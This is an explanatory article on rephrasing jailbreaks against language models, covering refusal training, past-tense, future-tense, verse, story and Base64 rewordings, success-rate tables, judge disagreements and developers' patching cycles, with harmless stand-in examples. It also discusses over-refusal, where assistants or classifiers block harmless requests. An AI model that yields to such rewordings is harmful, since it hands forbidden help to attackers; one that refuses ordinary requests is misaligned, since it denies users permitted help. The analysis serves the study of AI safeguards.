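# Jailbreaks by Rephrasing: Why AI Safeguards Fail Against Requests Their Designers Did Not Foresee

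## How AI safeguards are built and how rewording gets past them

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developers meant it to withhold. The models discussed here are large language models, which reply to text with text and underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A safeguard is any measure against harmful help, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around the model. A rephrasing attack is a simple jailbreak in which the user keeps the aim of a refused request but changes its wording, style, tense or language. This takes no programming skill or access to the model's internals, yet in one well-known experiment, switching to the past tense was enough to get past the refusals of several leading models.

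### How a model learns to refuse

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous body of text and adjusts the model until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Much of the text comes from the internet, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) notes that the model can pick up toxic behaviour along with grammar and facts. Learning to predict text does not by itself teach the model which requests to decline.

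Refusal training comes afterwards, as part of the post-training that turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of which are refusals. In preference training, it is given two answers to the same request, one marked as better. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, built such pairs by sampling three answers from the model to each harmful request and keeping a pair when they included both a refusal and an unsafe answer. The researchers also added harmless one-sentence requests built like the harmful ones. Without them, nearly every short command in the safety data would have led to a refusal, and a model could have learned to refuse short commands whatever they asked for.

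The published training data of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, show how small this part of the training is. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Post-training used 45 billion, less than a hundredth as many (*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026). About 5% of the prompts in the supervised stage of the chat version (110,295 of 2,152,112) came from safety datasets. Not all of those prompts call for a refusal, because one of the datasets, WildJailbreak, also contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, 2026).

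Even so, the training changes behaviour a good deal. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the smaller Olmo 3 model harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark at successive stages of training. Unsafe answers fell from 39.0% before post-training to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and the rate was 3.9% in the finished chat model. These figures apply to the kinds of request in the benchmark and don't show how the model responds when a user asks in some other way.

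Developers have also changed what they train for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI used to train its ChatGPT models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent, and that this made them unreliable when a prompt obscured the intent. Since GPT-5, the company has trained for the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. OpenAI's post of the same title gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The wording doesn't show whether the question comes from a schoolchild or from someone building explosives, and it may be either.

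Developers now place guard classifiers around the trained model. These are separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them. In a July 2026 post on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes cybersecurity classifiers that work alongside safety training, access controls and later monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. A rewording that gets past the model's own refusal may therefore still fail against the deployed product, so an experiment on the model alone does not establish how well the product resists rewording.

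### The book-club assistant

Suppose a book club sets up an assistant to discuss the month's novel and tells it not to reveal the ending. To reinforce this, the developer trains the assistant on a few hundred examples in which a member asks outright how the book ends and the assistant declines. When a member asks, "How does the novel end?", the assistant politely declines. She then asks for a letter that the heroine might write to her sister a year after the story ends. The assistant writes one that mentions the husband's funeral, which gives away the ending.

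Her second request is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the examples used to train the safeguard. The term is relative to a particular set of training data. The assistant's pretraining data included many letters, but the refusal examples included none.

To measure how serious the weakness is, a tester might collect 100 forbidden questions about different novels, rewrite each one as a letter, and find that 30 of the letters obtain the ending. The attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden answer, is then 30% at one attempt per question. The rate means little without the number of attempts, because repeated attempts can raise it sharply. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Real attempts are not independent, since if one letter fails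 to get an answer, another letter asking the same question may well fail too.

A person, model or rule, called the judge, also has to decide whether an answer gives the ending away. If the heroine writes only that she has put on black, a strict judge would say this reveals the ending, but a lenient one would not. Latif and colleagues used a language model as their main judge and warn that rates from different evaluators are not interchangeable. They also judged the tested model's visible reasoning separately from its final answer, because a model can give harmful help while reasoning and then refuse. In the book club example, the assistant might work through the funeral scene in its visible reasoning and then decline to discuss it.

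The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which an assistant refuses a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a member asks what time the meeting ends, and the assistant replies that it cannot discuss endings. Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that contain sensitive words. Some over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of mostly harmless cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block out of caution, and made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

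### Attacks of other kinds

Some attacks defeat the same safeguards without rewording the request. An attacker can add a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader but disrupts the model's refusal. *Explained*, a November 2026 article by Kumari in the newspaper Business Standard, lists such strings among the known techniques. In the book club example, the attacker would ask the plain question and add gibberish after it. A filter for unreadable text might catch the gibberish, but it would not catch a well-written letter.

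Attackers can hide instructions in a document that someone else gives the assistant. For example, a member uploads a review of the novel in which somebody has planted an instruction to post the ending to the whole group. The member has asked for nothing improper, but the assistant makes the mistake of obeying text it should only read.

Retraining changes the model itself, whereas rephrasing a request leaves the model unchanged and requires only a chat window. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in earlier work on chat models, further training easily undid safety training, and even harmless data could weaken it. In the paper's own experiments, on models that act through software tools, the safety gains survived later training for helpfulness.

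### Two proposed causes

The usual explanation of why rewording works comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes. One is competing objectives. A model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set the first two aims against the third. The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so the model can understand kinds of request it never learned to refuse.

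In the book club, a member who asks for a complete study guide and insists that every chapter get equal treatment exploits competing objectives, because the assistant cannot both follow the instruction and keep the secret. A member who asks for the ending in Portuguese, in rhymed couplets or in an unusual tense exploits mismatched generalisation if the refusal examples were all plain English questions in the present tense. The heroine's letter fits both mechanisms because it is a form the assistant has not learned to refuse and also an innocent-looking writing task, which it has learned to carry out. Real attacks are often just as hard to categorise. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) places verse mainly under mismatched generalisation and story framing mainly under competing objectives, but adds that both mechanisms probably operate at once.

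Wei and colleagues tested their account in April and May 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They took 32 harmful requests from the two companies' red-teaming work (authorised attempts to find a system's weaknesses) and tried each with a range of attacks. They labelled the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if it drew a harmful answer on the topic of the original request, even if the answer was inaccurate or useless.

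When asked plainly, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% of the 32 requests and Claude to none. Most single tricks worked on fewer than half of the requests. Combining tricks worked much better, and the best combination succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. An attacker who could choose among 28 attacks would have succeeded on all 32 requests with every model. The researchers then ran their three strongest attacks on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

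The evidence for these causes comes from smaller comparisons. One attack told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an eager opening, and worked on 22% of the requests. With a neutral greeting instead, the rate fell to 6%, which fits the idea that the model's tendency to continue text naturally was overriding its refusal. The evidence for mismatched generalisation came from Base64, a scheme that rewrites text as a run of letters and digits. (This is recoding rather than rewording, but the proposed mechanism is the same.) GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand the encoded requests and gave harmful answers to 3% of them, while GPT-4, the more capable model, could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%.

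Wei and colleagues concluded that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. For example, a guard classifier that handles only English does little to protect an assistant that also handles Portuguese. They were more cautious about why safeguards fail, because they had no access to the companies' training data. They could only infer which kinds of input the safety training had missed, and they called their confirmation indirect.

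All three models have long been superseded, so these percentages don't describe current systems. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure is comparable with those of 2023, because the requests, attacks and judges all differ. Papers from 2026 still draw on the two causes. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* starts from both, while *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do About It?* lists them only as possible explanations. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness. Even for the kinds of input that safety training covers, examples can be so sparse that a small change to the input makes the model answer. Nonsense strings seem to fit this third cause better than either of the original two.

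### The repair cycle

Developers fix jailbreaks much as software companies fix bugs. Someone finds a failure, the developer reproduces it and patches the safeguard, and testers try the attack again.

A red team, an outside researcher or an ordinary user may find a jailbreak. Anthropic, for instance, takes reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Reporting a jailbreak does not guarantee that the developer will fix it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Gleave and his co-authors draw on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. They say developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables and do not promise to act.

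Reproducing a failure takes some care because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The book club's developer would want to know whether the heroine's letter gives the ending away every time or one time in twenty, and whether the same request works for other novels. The patch might then be new training examples in which members ask for such letters and the assistant declines, or a stricter setting on a guard classifier, which could increase over-refusal. Finally, the developer reruns the attack that prompted the patch, and usually older ones too. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests of this sort, which check the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

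A regression test contains only attacks that somebody has already found. If the club's assistant now refuses to write the heroine's letter, the developer has learned that the letter no longer works, but not whether the assistant would also refuse to write her diary or the husband's obituary in the local paper. The value of the patch depends on whether it covers more than the case that prompted it.

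Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Of four role-play attacks from a public jailbreak-sharing site, three never worked on Claude and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. On GPT-4, the most effective of the four worked on 75%. Claude even refused a harmless control question when it was asked using the role-play prompts. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack worked on Claude.

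## The past-tense experiment

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025) tested a much smaller change than asking for a novel's ending through a letter from its heroine. The two researchers, who work at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, took requests that leading models refuse and turned them into questions about the past. They released the study as a preprint in 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In their main result, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of direct requests and to 88% of the same requests when the researchers allowed 20 past-tense attempts at each.

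### How the experiment worked

The 100 requests came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten categories of harm, including fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to reword them, giving it a few examples to follow. For instance, a harmless request such as "Write a guide to baking sourdough" might become "How did people bake sourdough in the 2010s?" Besides changing the tense, this rewording turns a command into a question about other people and names a specific decade.

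The researchers set both the rewording model and the target model to vary their output at random, so each attempt produced a new rewording and a new answer. The attack succeeded on a request if at least one of up to 20 attempts produced a harmful answer. They left out tricks that would have made the attack stronger, such as telling the model how to begin its reply, because they wanted to expose a gap in refusal training rather than build the best possible jailbreak.

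Three judges scored the answers. GPT-4 rated each one from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning that the answer fully carried out the original request. Llama-3 70B, a model from Meta, labelled each answer safe or unsafe and was instructed to choose "unsafe" only if the answer contained specific harmful details. The third judge was a simple rule from earlier research. It is the least trustworthy because it counted 34% of GPT-4o mini's answers to direct requests as harmful, while the two model judges counted 1%.

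The table shows the percentage of the 100 requests to which each model gave a harmful answer. The past-tense and future-tense figures are based on up to 20 attempts per request.

| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 judge) | Past tense (rule) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 32 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 61 | 5 |
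| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 73 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 68 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 70 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 80 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 73 | 61 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 50 | 77 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 82 | 56 |

Direct requests almost always failed, so refusal training had worked on the form of request it was presumably designed for. Llama-3 8B resisted the rewordings best, but the researchers had given it a standing instruction to avoid harmful content, while the other models ran with their default instructions or none. Its 27% result therefore reflects both the training and the instruction.

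GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the past-tense questions slightly better than the newer GPT-4o. In the Base64 test by Wei and colleagues, the weaker model was safer because it could not read the encoded request. Failure to understand the request cannot explain the result here, since GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the past-tense questions itself.

### Which requests resisted

On most models, the attack almost always succeeded for requests about malware and hacking, economic harm, fraud, and government decisions. It was consistently less successful for harassment, disinformation, and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in these three categories contain more conspicuous words, which may trigger a refusal in any tense. They also noticed that the attack worked poorly when a request was very specific, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, and well when it called for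 general knowledge.

The second observation may account for part of the first. Someone who wants disinformation often wants a finished text, such as a false news story. If the reworded question asks how people wrote such stories, the model can answer it fully without writing one, and a judge that looks for the story will count the attempt as a failed jailbreak. If so, some of the resistance arises because the reworded question no longer asks for the text, rather than from the model's caution.

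The study spread 100 requests over ten categories, so each category's rate is based on only about ten requests. This limits the weight of the 100% figure for hacking and fraud in *Researchers uncover an all-too-easy trick to bypass LLM safeguards*, The Decoder's press report on the study. The journalist also reproduced the effect on GPT-4o himself, which confirms that it needed no special equipment, but a single success is not enough to estimate a success rate.

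### What 20 attempts add

Part of the jump from 1% to 88% comes from repeated attempts. A single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o, which is a better figure to compare with the 1% for direct requests. The difference is still very large.

The two past-tense figures together also show how unevenly the weakness is spread. Suppose every request had the same 57% chance of success on every attempt, and that the attempts were independent. The chance of at least one success in 20 would be

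1 − 0.43²⁰ ≈ 0.99999995.

If all the requests had been equally easy to get past the model's safeguards, only about one in 20 million would have failed in every rewording. In the experiment, 12 out of 100 did, so some requests must have been harder than others. Many must have worked at nearly every attempt, while a minority failed in nearly every rewording.

A crude model with two groups of requests comes closer. If 12 requests never succeed and the other 88 succeed 65% of the time, the success rate on the first attempt is the observed 57%. The total would then reach about 87% by the fourth attempt and hardly rise afterwards. The curves measured across language models often began to flatten only after about ten attempts, which suggests a range of difficulty between the two extremes.

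Persistence matters most when a single attempt rarely works. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success on every request, 20 attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of requests. A developer who tested each rewording once would find that the safeguard held 95% of the time, even though an attacker who could try 20 times would get through on most requests.

A 20-attempt success rate is, by itself, a poor guide to the rate for a single attempt. A uniform 10% chance per attempt would produce GPT-4o's 88%, but its actual rate on the first attempt was 57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 53% would require only a 3.7% chance per attempt if all requests were alike. Because requests differ, its average rate for one attempt was probably higher.

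A request that fails in 20 attempts may still succeed with more. Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed 100 attempts for each of 50 other requests, and they jailbroke GPT-4o on all 50.

### Past and future

Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with future-tense questions to test whether models simply fail to recognise requests in an unfamiliar tense, in which case the future tense should work about as well as the past. The success rate was lower for every model in the table. It fell from 88% to 61% for GPT-4o, from 74% to 59% for Gemma-2 9B, and from 53% to 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For most models, the future tense still worked far better than a direct request.

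The researchers offer two explanations for why models refuse past-tense requests less often. Refusal training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, so models have had more practice refusing them. Alternatively, models may treat a question about the future as a sign of planning and a question about the past as history. The researchers could not determine which explanation is right because they did not have the companies' training data.

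The future-tense test also serves as a control. Future-tense questions share the other changes that come with the rewording, such as the switch from a command to a question, so a gap between past and future is evidence that the direction in time matters. However, the appendix prints the past-tense instruction under the heading for the future-tense one, both in the preprint by Andriushchenko and Flammarion and in the published version. This is almost certainly a copying error, since running the same instruction twice would hardly give 53% and then 5% on the same model. But without the exact wording of the future-tense instruction, readers cannot check whether the two sets of questions differed only in tense.

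### Reasoning models and an input filter

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had trained them to reason about its usage policies and said this made them much harder to jailbreak. Under the GPT-4 judge, the past-tense attack still succeeded on 78% of requests with o1-preview and 84% with o1-mini. Under the Llama-3 judge, it succeeded on 50% with each model.

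In successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning that OpenAI shows to users often described the request as possibly harmful, then as historical. The model then answered, sometimes in more detail than it should have. This fits the second explanation for the gap between past and future better than the first, because a model that had merely never met such questions in training would have no reason to raise possible harm and then dismiss it. However, a summary is only a partial record of how a model reached its answer, and the observation comes from reading examples without counting them.

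The o1 models also came with a guard classifier that filtered incoming requests. It blocked 78% of present-tense requests on average and 27% of past-tense ones. The researchers had made no effort to defeat it and could not inspect it. At the 27% rate, an attacker who sends 20 past-tense rewordings can expect about 15 to reach the model.

That result matters for any defence with several layers. If a model and a filter each miss half of a set of attacks, and their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of the attacks will pass both. If they miss the same attacks, half will pass, and the filter adds nothing. The o1 filter did stop some past-tense requests, but the wording that weakened the model's refusals also weakened the filter.

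### Is a historical question the same request?

Asking how people did something in the past may be a different request from asking how to do it now, and often a more innocent one. Historians, students and novelists regularly ask such questions. If the rephrased question is harmless, a model that answers it has made no mistake, and the experiment has only shown that the model responds differently to a different question.

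The design partly guards against this, because the judges compared each answer with the original request, not the reworded question. In the sourdough example, an answer about the fashion for home baking in the 2010s would satisfy the question about the past but would not count as a guide. An answer with quantities, timings and an oven temperature would count, because the reader could bake from it.

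The measured success rates depend heavily on how well the judges apply this standard, and their results differed substantially. The GPT-4 judge counted successes on 88% of requests to GPT-4o, and the Llama-3 judge on 65%. The Llama-3 judge's figure was half of GPT-4's for Phi-3-Mini and a third of it for Llama-3 8B. The Llama-3 judge was stricter and counted only answers with specific details, so some of the gap probably consists of answers that discussed the topic without giving usable help, though the disagreement alone does not show which judge was right.

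Repeated attempts make such errors matter more. A judge that wrongly labels 5% of harmless historical answers as harmful would, over 20 independent attempts, report a "success" on 64% of requests even if the model never gave any real help. The 20-attempt rates, including those from the stricter judge, are therefore weaker evidence than they look. GPT-4o's one-attempt rate of 57% is much harder to dismiss, because the judge would have to be wrong about more than half of the answers.

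Andriushchenko and Flammarion concede part of the objection. Many of o1's answers that the judges counted as jailbreaks did not meet OpenAI's own definition of one. A model asked for an article might explain in general terms how people write such articles, or it might give a recipe without the detailed steps. The researchers describe these answers as often less useful to an attacker, so the high success rates for o1 overstate the practical danger. They call for a finer measure of usefulness than the field normally uses.

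Answers to past-tense questions vary widely in how much they would help someone do harm. OpenAI (2025) published two examples from a joint exercise in which it and Anthropic tested each other's models. In the first, the original prompt asked for the most effective tactics for promoting racism. When asked about the past instead, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 listed segregation laws, propaganda and false racial science, and explained why people should learn to recognise them. A school history book contains the same information, though OpenAI presents this as a failure. In the second, a restaurant owner wanted to deceive a health inspector. When asked what owners had done in the past, OpenAI's o4-mini described the methods in enough detail for someone to copy them, so the past-tense question was as useful to the asker as a present-tense one.

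The objection is strongest when the original request asks for a new text or an opinion. It is weakest when the request asks for a method, because a reader can still follow a method described in the past tense. The attack also did best in the categories that ask for methods.

A developer cannot simply refuse questions about the past, because students of history ask them too. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports on a jailbreak defence for diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a whole passage over several rounds. On XSTest, a test of over-refusal, the defence made all three models tested refuse more questions about historical events. Out of 19 such questions, the net increase in refusals was four each for two models and two for the third, though the sample is tiny.

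### Tests on later models

Every model in the 2024 experiment is now out of date. Researchers have since tried past-tense requests on newer models, though none has repeated the original design exactly.

OpenAI's part of the joint exercise, published in August 2025, used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations of each, including the past tense. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally robust, but OpenAI found them most vulnerable to the past tense. Well-known role-play attacks and requests in unusual formats had largely stopped working on them. OpenAI's own reasoning model o3 resisted the past tense better, while rephrasing worked much more consistently on the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason before answering.

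OpenAI gives no separate success rate for the past tense, so these comparisons rest on its staff's reading of the answers. In the overall jailbreak scores, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but staff who reviewed the answers manually attributed most of that difference to errors by the automatic judge, which often marked an answer as harmful when the model had declined politely or steered the user towards something legal. OpenAI was also testing a competitor's models with a test built in-house, and it warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from the results.

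*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, December 2025) reports tests of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 60 harmful requests based on threats in West Africa, such as local kinds of fraud. Said and Sani wrote each request in four versions: present tense, past tense, future tense, and a mix of past and future in one question. They tried each version once in English and once in Hausa. Over both languages, the three models gave harmful answers to 60.0% of present-tense requests, 84.4% of past-tense requests and 42.8% of future-tense requests. The English results, the closest match to the earlier experiment, were as follows.

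| Model | Present (%) | Past (%) | Future (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38 | 83 | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 92 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 85 | 43 |

Past-tense requests still succeed more often than future-tense ones after more than a year of new models. In 2024 almost no direct request succeeded, but in this study more than half did. Some of the requests, such as those about cheating in exams or tampering with electricity meters, are milder than most of JailbreakBench, and models may never have learned to refuse them firmly. Comparing the 84.4% with GPT-4o's 57% or 88% therefore does not show that models have become worse. The study does provide evidence that rephrasing raised the success rate for each model, with the largest increase, 45 percentage points in English, for GPT-5.1.

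Said and Sani used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge the answers, and asked two human experts to label 270 of the 1,440. The human labels agreed with 94% of the judge's unsafe ratings. The judge missed harmful answers more often than it labeled harmless ones unsafe. Most jailbreak studies check their results less well. Still, the most common kind of unsafe answer presented harmful information as a lesson from history, so the doubt about innocent historical questions applies here too.

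One result differs from the 2024 experiment, in which future-tense questions succeeded more often than direct requests. Said and Sani found that they succeeded less often, and take this as a sign that models are wary of speculation. The number of attempts may explain part of the difference, since the earlier study allowed 20. The questions may also have contributed, because Said and Sani asked what people would do ten years from now, and the answer may contain little that anyone could use today, even if the model answers freely.

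Past-tense rewording also works on image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tested 100 requests from the original study's benchmark on GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and the older open model SD-XL. A single past-tense rewording succeeded for 34% of requests on average. Strengthening the historical setting after each refusal raised the rate to 62%. The abstract gives higher rates for the same systems, from 67% to 100%, and the paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures. All of the figures rely on a single model, GPT-4o, to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

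The more useful finding is that rewordings worked much better when they read naturally as questions about history. This suggests that the verb ending matters less than the impression that the user is asking about history. The sourdough question also gives that impression by mentioning "people" and a decade. A developer who trained a model only on requests with past-tense verbs might therefore be fixing the wrong problem. None of these three studies tested a chat model released in 2026, so they don't show how well the newest assistants resist the attack.

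## Experiments with verse, persuasion and translation

Experiments with other kinds of rewording suggest that refusals fail on more than questions about the past, so adding past-tense examples to the training data would not be enough to fix them. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) turned harmful requests into poems and sent them to 25 models from nine developers. Most of the researchers work at Icaro Lab, part of the Italian company DEXAI, or at Sapienza University in Rome.

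### Poems by hand and by machine

The researchers wrote 20 poems themselves, in English and Italian. Each poem uses metaphor to describe a short scene and ends with one explicit instruction. They published a harmless stand-in that describes a baker's oven and ends with a request for instructions for making a layered cake. In the real poems, they asked for help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, the manipulation of people, and AI systems that escape human control.

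A larger test used 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of harm, including defamation, violent crime and breaches of privacy. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 turned each request into a poem, with five of the hand-written poems as style examples. Each of the 25 models then received every request once in prose and once in verse, which produced about 60,000 answers. Three language models judged each answer safe or unsafe by majority vote, and five people labelled 600 answers as a check.

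The hand-written poems drew harmful answers 62% of the time on average. GPT-5 nano answered none of the 20 poems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all of them. On the benchmark, the success rate was 8.08% in prose and 43.07% in verse. These rates are for single attempts, so the closest comparison from the tense experiment is GPT-4o's 57%, though the requests, models and judges all differ.

The benchmark results varied enormously by developer. The table rounds them to whole numbers, and the rises come from the unrounded rates.

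| Developer | Prose (%) | Verse (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10 | 72 | 62 |
| Google | 9 | 66 | 57 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6 | 62 | 56 |
| Mistral AI | 22 | 71 | 49 |
| Moonshot AI | 6 | 52 | 46 |
| Meta | 8 | 47 | 38 |
| xAI | 12 | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly safer when requests were written in verse. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 2.27% (about 27 answers) to 0.60% (about 7). More than nine in ten of the machine-written poems failed against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Given these results, the word "universal" in the paper's title is too strong. The hand-written poems did much better against some of these models, succeeding 45% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% against Claude Opus 4.1.

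The abstract's claim that verse worked up to 18 times as often as prose matches the result for only one model, Qwen3-Max, where the success rate rose from 2.93% with prose to 55.44% with verse. Across all 25 models, verse worked about five times as often.

Verse raised the success rate for every kind of harm in the benchmark, most for privacy (from 8.07% to 52.78%) and least for sexual content (from 11.90% to 36.54%). Sexual content had also been one of the harder categories to jailbreak with past-tense questions. Among the hand-written poems, two about cyberattacks succeeded on 84% of models and one about psychological abuse on 24%. Each subject had only one poem, though, so a low success rate may be due to the poem rather than the subject.

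### Was it the verse?

The 62% figure doesn't show whether verse made the requests more successful, because the paper reports no results for the same 20 requests in prose. A table caption also calls the poems the "Top 20", so the researchers may have picked them from a larger batch because they worked.

A later paper from the same group, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason for caution. It tested 20 matched pairs of poems and prose requests on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The pairs cover the same four areas of risk, although the paper does not say whether the poems are the original ones. Human labellers judged that the model gave harmful answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions. Twenty pairs on one model are weak evidence, but if prose versions of the original poems drew harmful answers nearly as often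 as the poems did, verse would explain little of the 62%.

The benchmark is better evidence because it has a prose baseline. Sorokoletova and colleagues also ran a benchmark set of nearly the same size on Qwen3-14B, and the rate rose from 10.44% in prose to 46.92% in verse. But the poems in that set differed from the prose requests in more than form. They were on average 3.3 times as long, and the rewriting model was told to make each poem ask for practical guidance, which some of the original requests may not have done. If Bisconti and colleagues used a similar instruction, part of their 35-point rise comes from the added request for guidance.

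The choice of judges is another reason for doubt. All three (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking) were also among the 25 models under test, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the poems as well as answering them and helping to mark the answers. The paper reports "strong agreement" between the judges and the human labellers but gives no figure for it. In one place it describes the human sample as 5% of all answers, but 600 out of 60,000 is 1%. Bisconti and colleagues believe that their rates are probably too low, because they labelled cautiously, but they also cite research that model judges tend to overcount harmful answers, which would make the rates too high. An error that affected prose and verse equally could hardly turn 8% into 43%, so verse probably does increase the rate of harmful answers, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

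The paper's text also misreports some of its tables. For example, the text gives a range of 45–55% for the Claude models on the hand-written poems, but the table shows 10–45%.

Finally, the researchers tested each model with its provider's default settings. They did not try stricter settings or the extra filters a company might add in its own product. In a news article carried by The Indian Express, an Anthropic spokesperson said that Claude has several layers of protection and that getting past one does not get a user past the others. According to the article, poetic language tricked 31 systems, but the verse study tested only 25. The number 31 appears in a later study by the same group that used other literary styles.

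### Do smaller models resist better?

Within some families, the smaller models refused more often. GPT-5 nano gave harmful answers to 1.47% of the benchmark poems, GPT-5 mini to 3.73% and the full GPT-5 to 6.14%. Bisconti and colleagues offer two explanations. A small model may fail to work out the request behind the metaphors, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64 in the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues. Or it may fall back on refusing when an input looks strange.

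They tested neither idea. A simple first check would be to ask each model to restate in plain words the request in a harmless poem, and see whether the models that fail at this are the ones that refuse.

The pattern is also less regular than the paper claims. The smaller gpt-oss-20b answered 23.26% of the poems, while the larger gpt-oss-120b answered only 8.94%. Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-Max, and Llama 4 Scout did worse than the larger Llama 4 Maverick. A model's developer predicted its result better than its size did.

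### Stories, theology and bureaucratic prose

Sorokoletova and colleagues changed one feature at a time in 30 pairs of poems and prose requests to find out which part of a poem gets a harmful request past the safeguards. Removing the rhyme turned 5 of 30 successful poems into refusals. Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers, but in all seven the writer had replaced an obviously dangerous word with a milder one to make the rhyme. Putting the harmful vocabulary back into the poems and taking it out of the prose changed the outcomes consistently, which no purely poetic device did.

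This suggests that the models were reacting partly to particular words. Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave the same explanation for why some categories resisted the past tense. In the book club, a filter that looks for "ending" and "dies" would catch the plain question but miss a sonnet about the last page, as well as a plain sentence without those words. However, the experiment covers only one model, and changing one feature of a poem nearly always changes others.

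If word choice and general strangeness matter more than verse, other unusual styles should also work. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* describes a test in which researchers placed harmful content in 40 science-fiction stories and asked 26 models for a literary analysis. The success rate was 71.3%, although the tables attribute that figure to all 40 stories in one place and to the ten best in others. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 had each given harmful answers to 10% of the hand-written poems, but did so for 33% and 43% of the stories. Model size made no substantial difference this time. A model's resistance to verse was a poor predictor of its resistance to stories, even though the same people designed both attacks.

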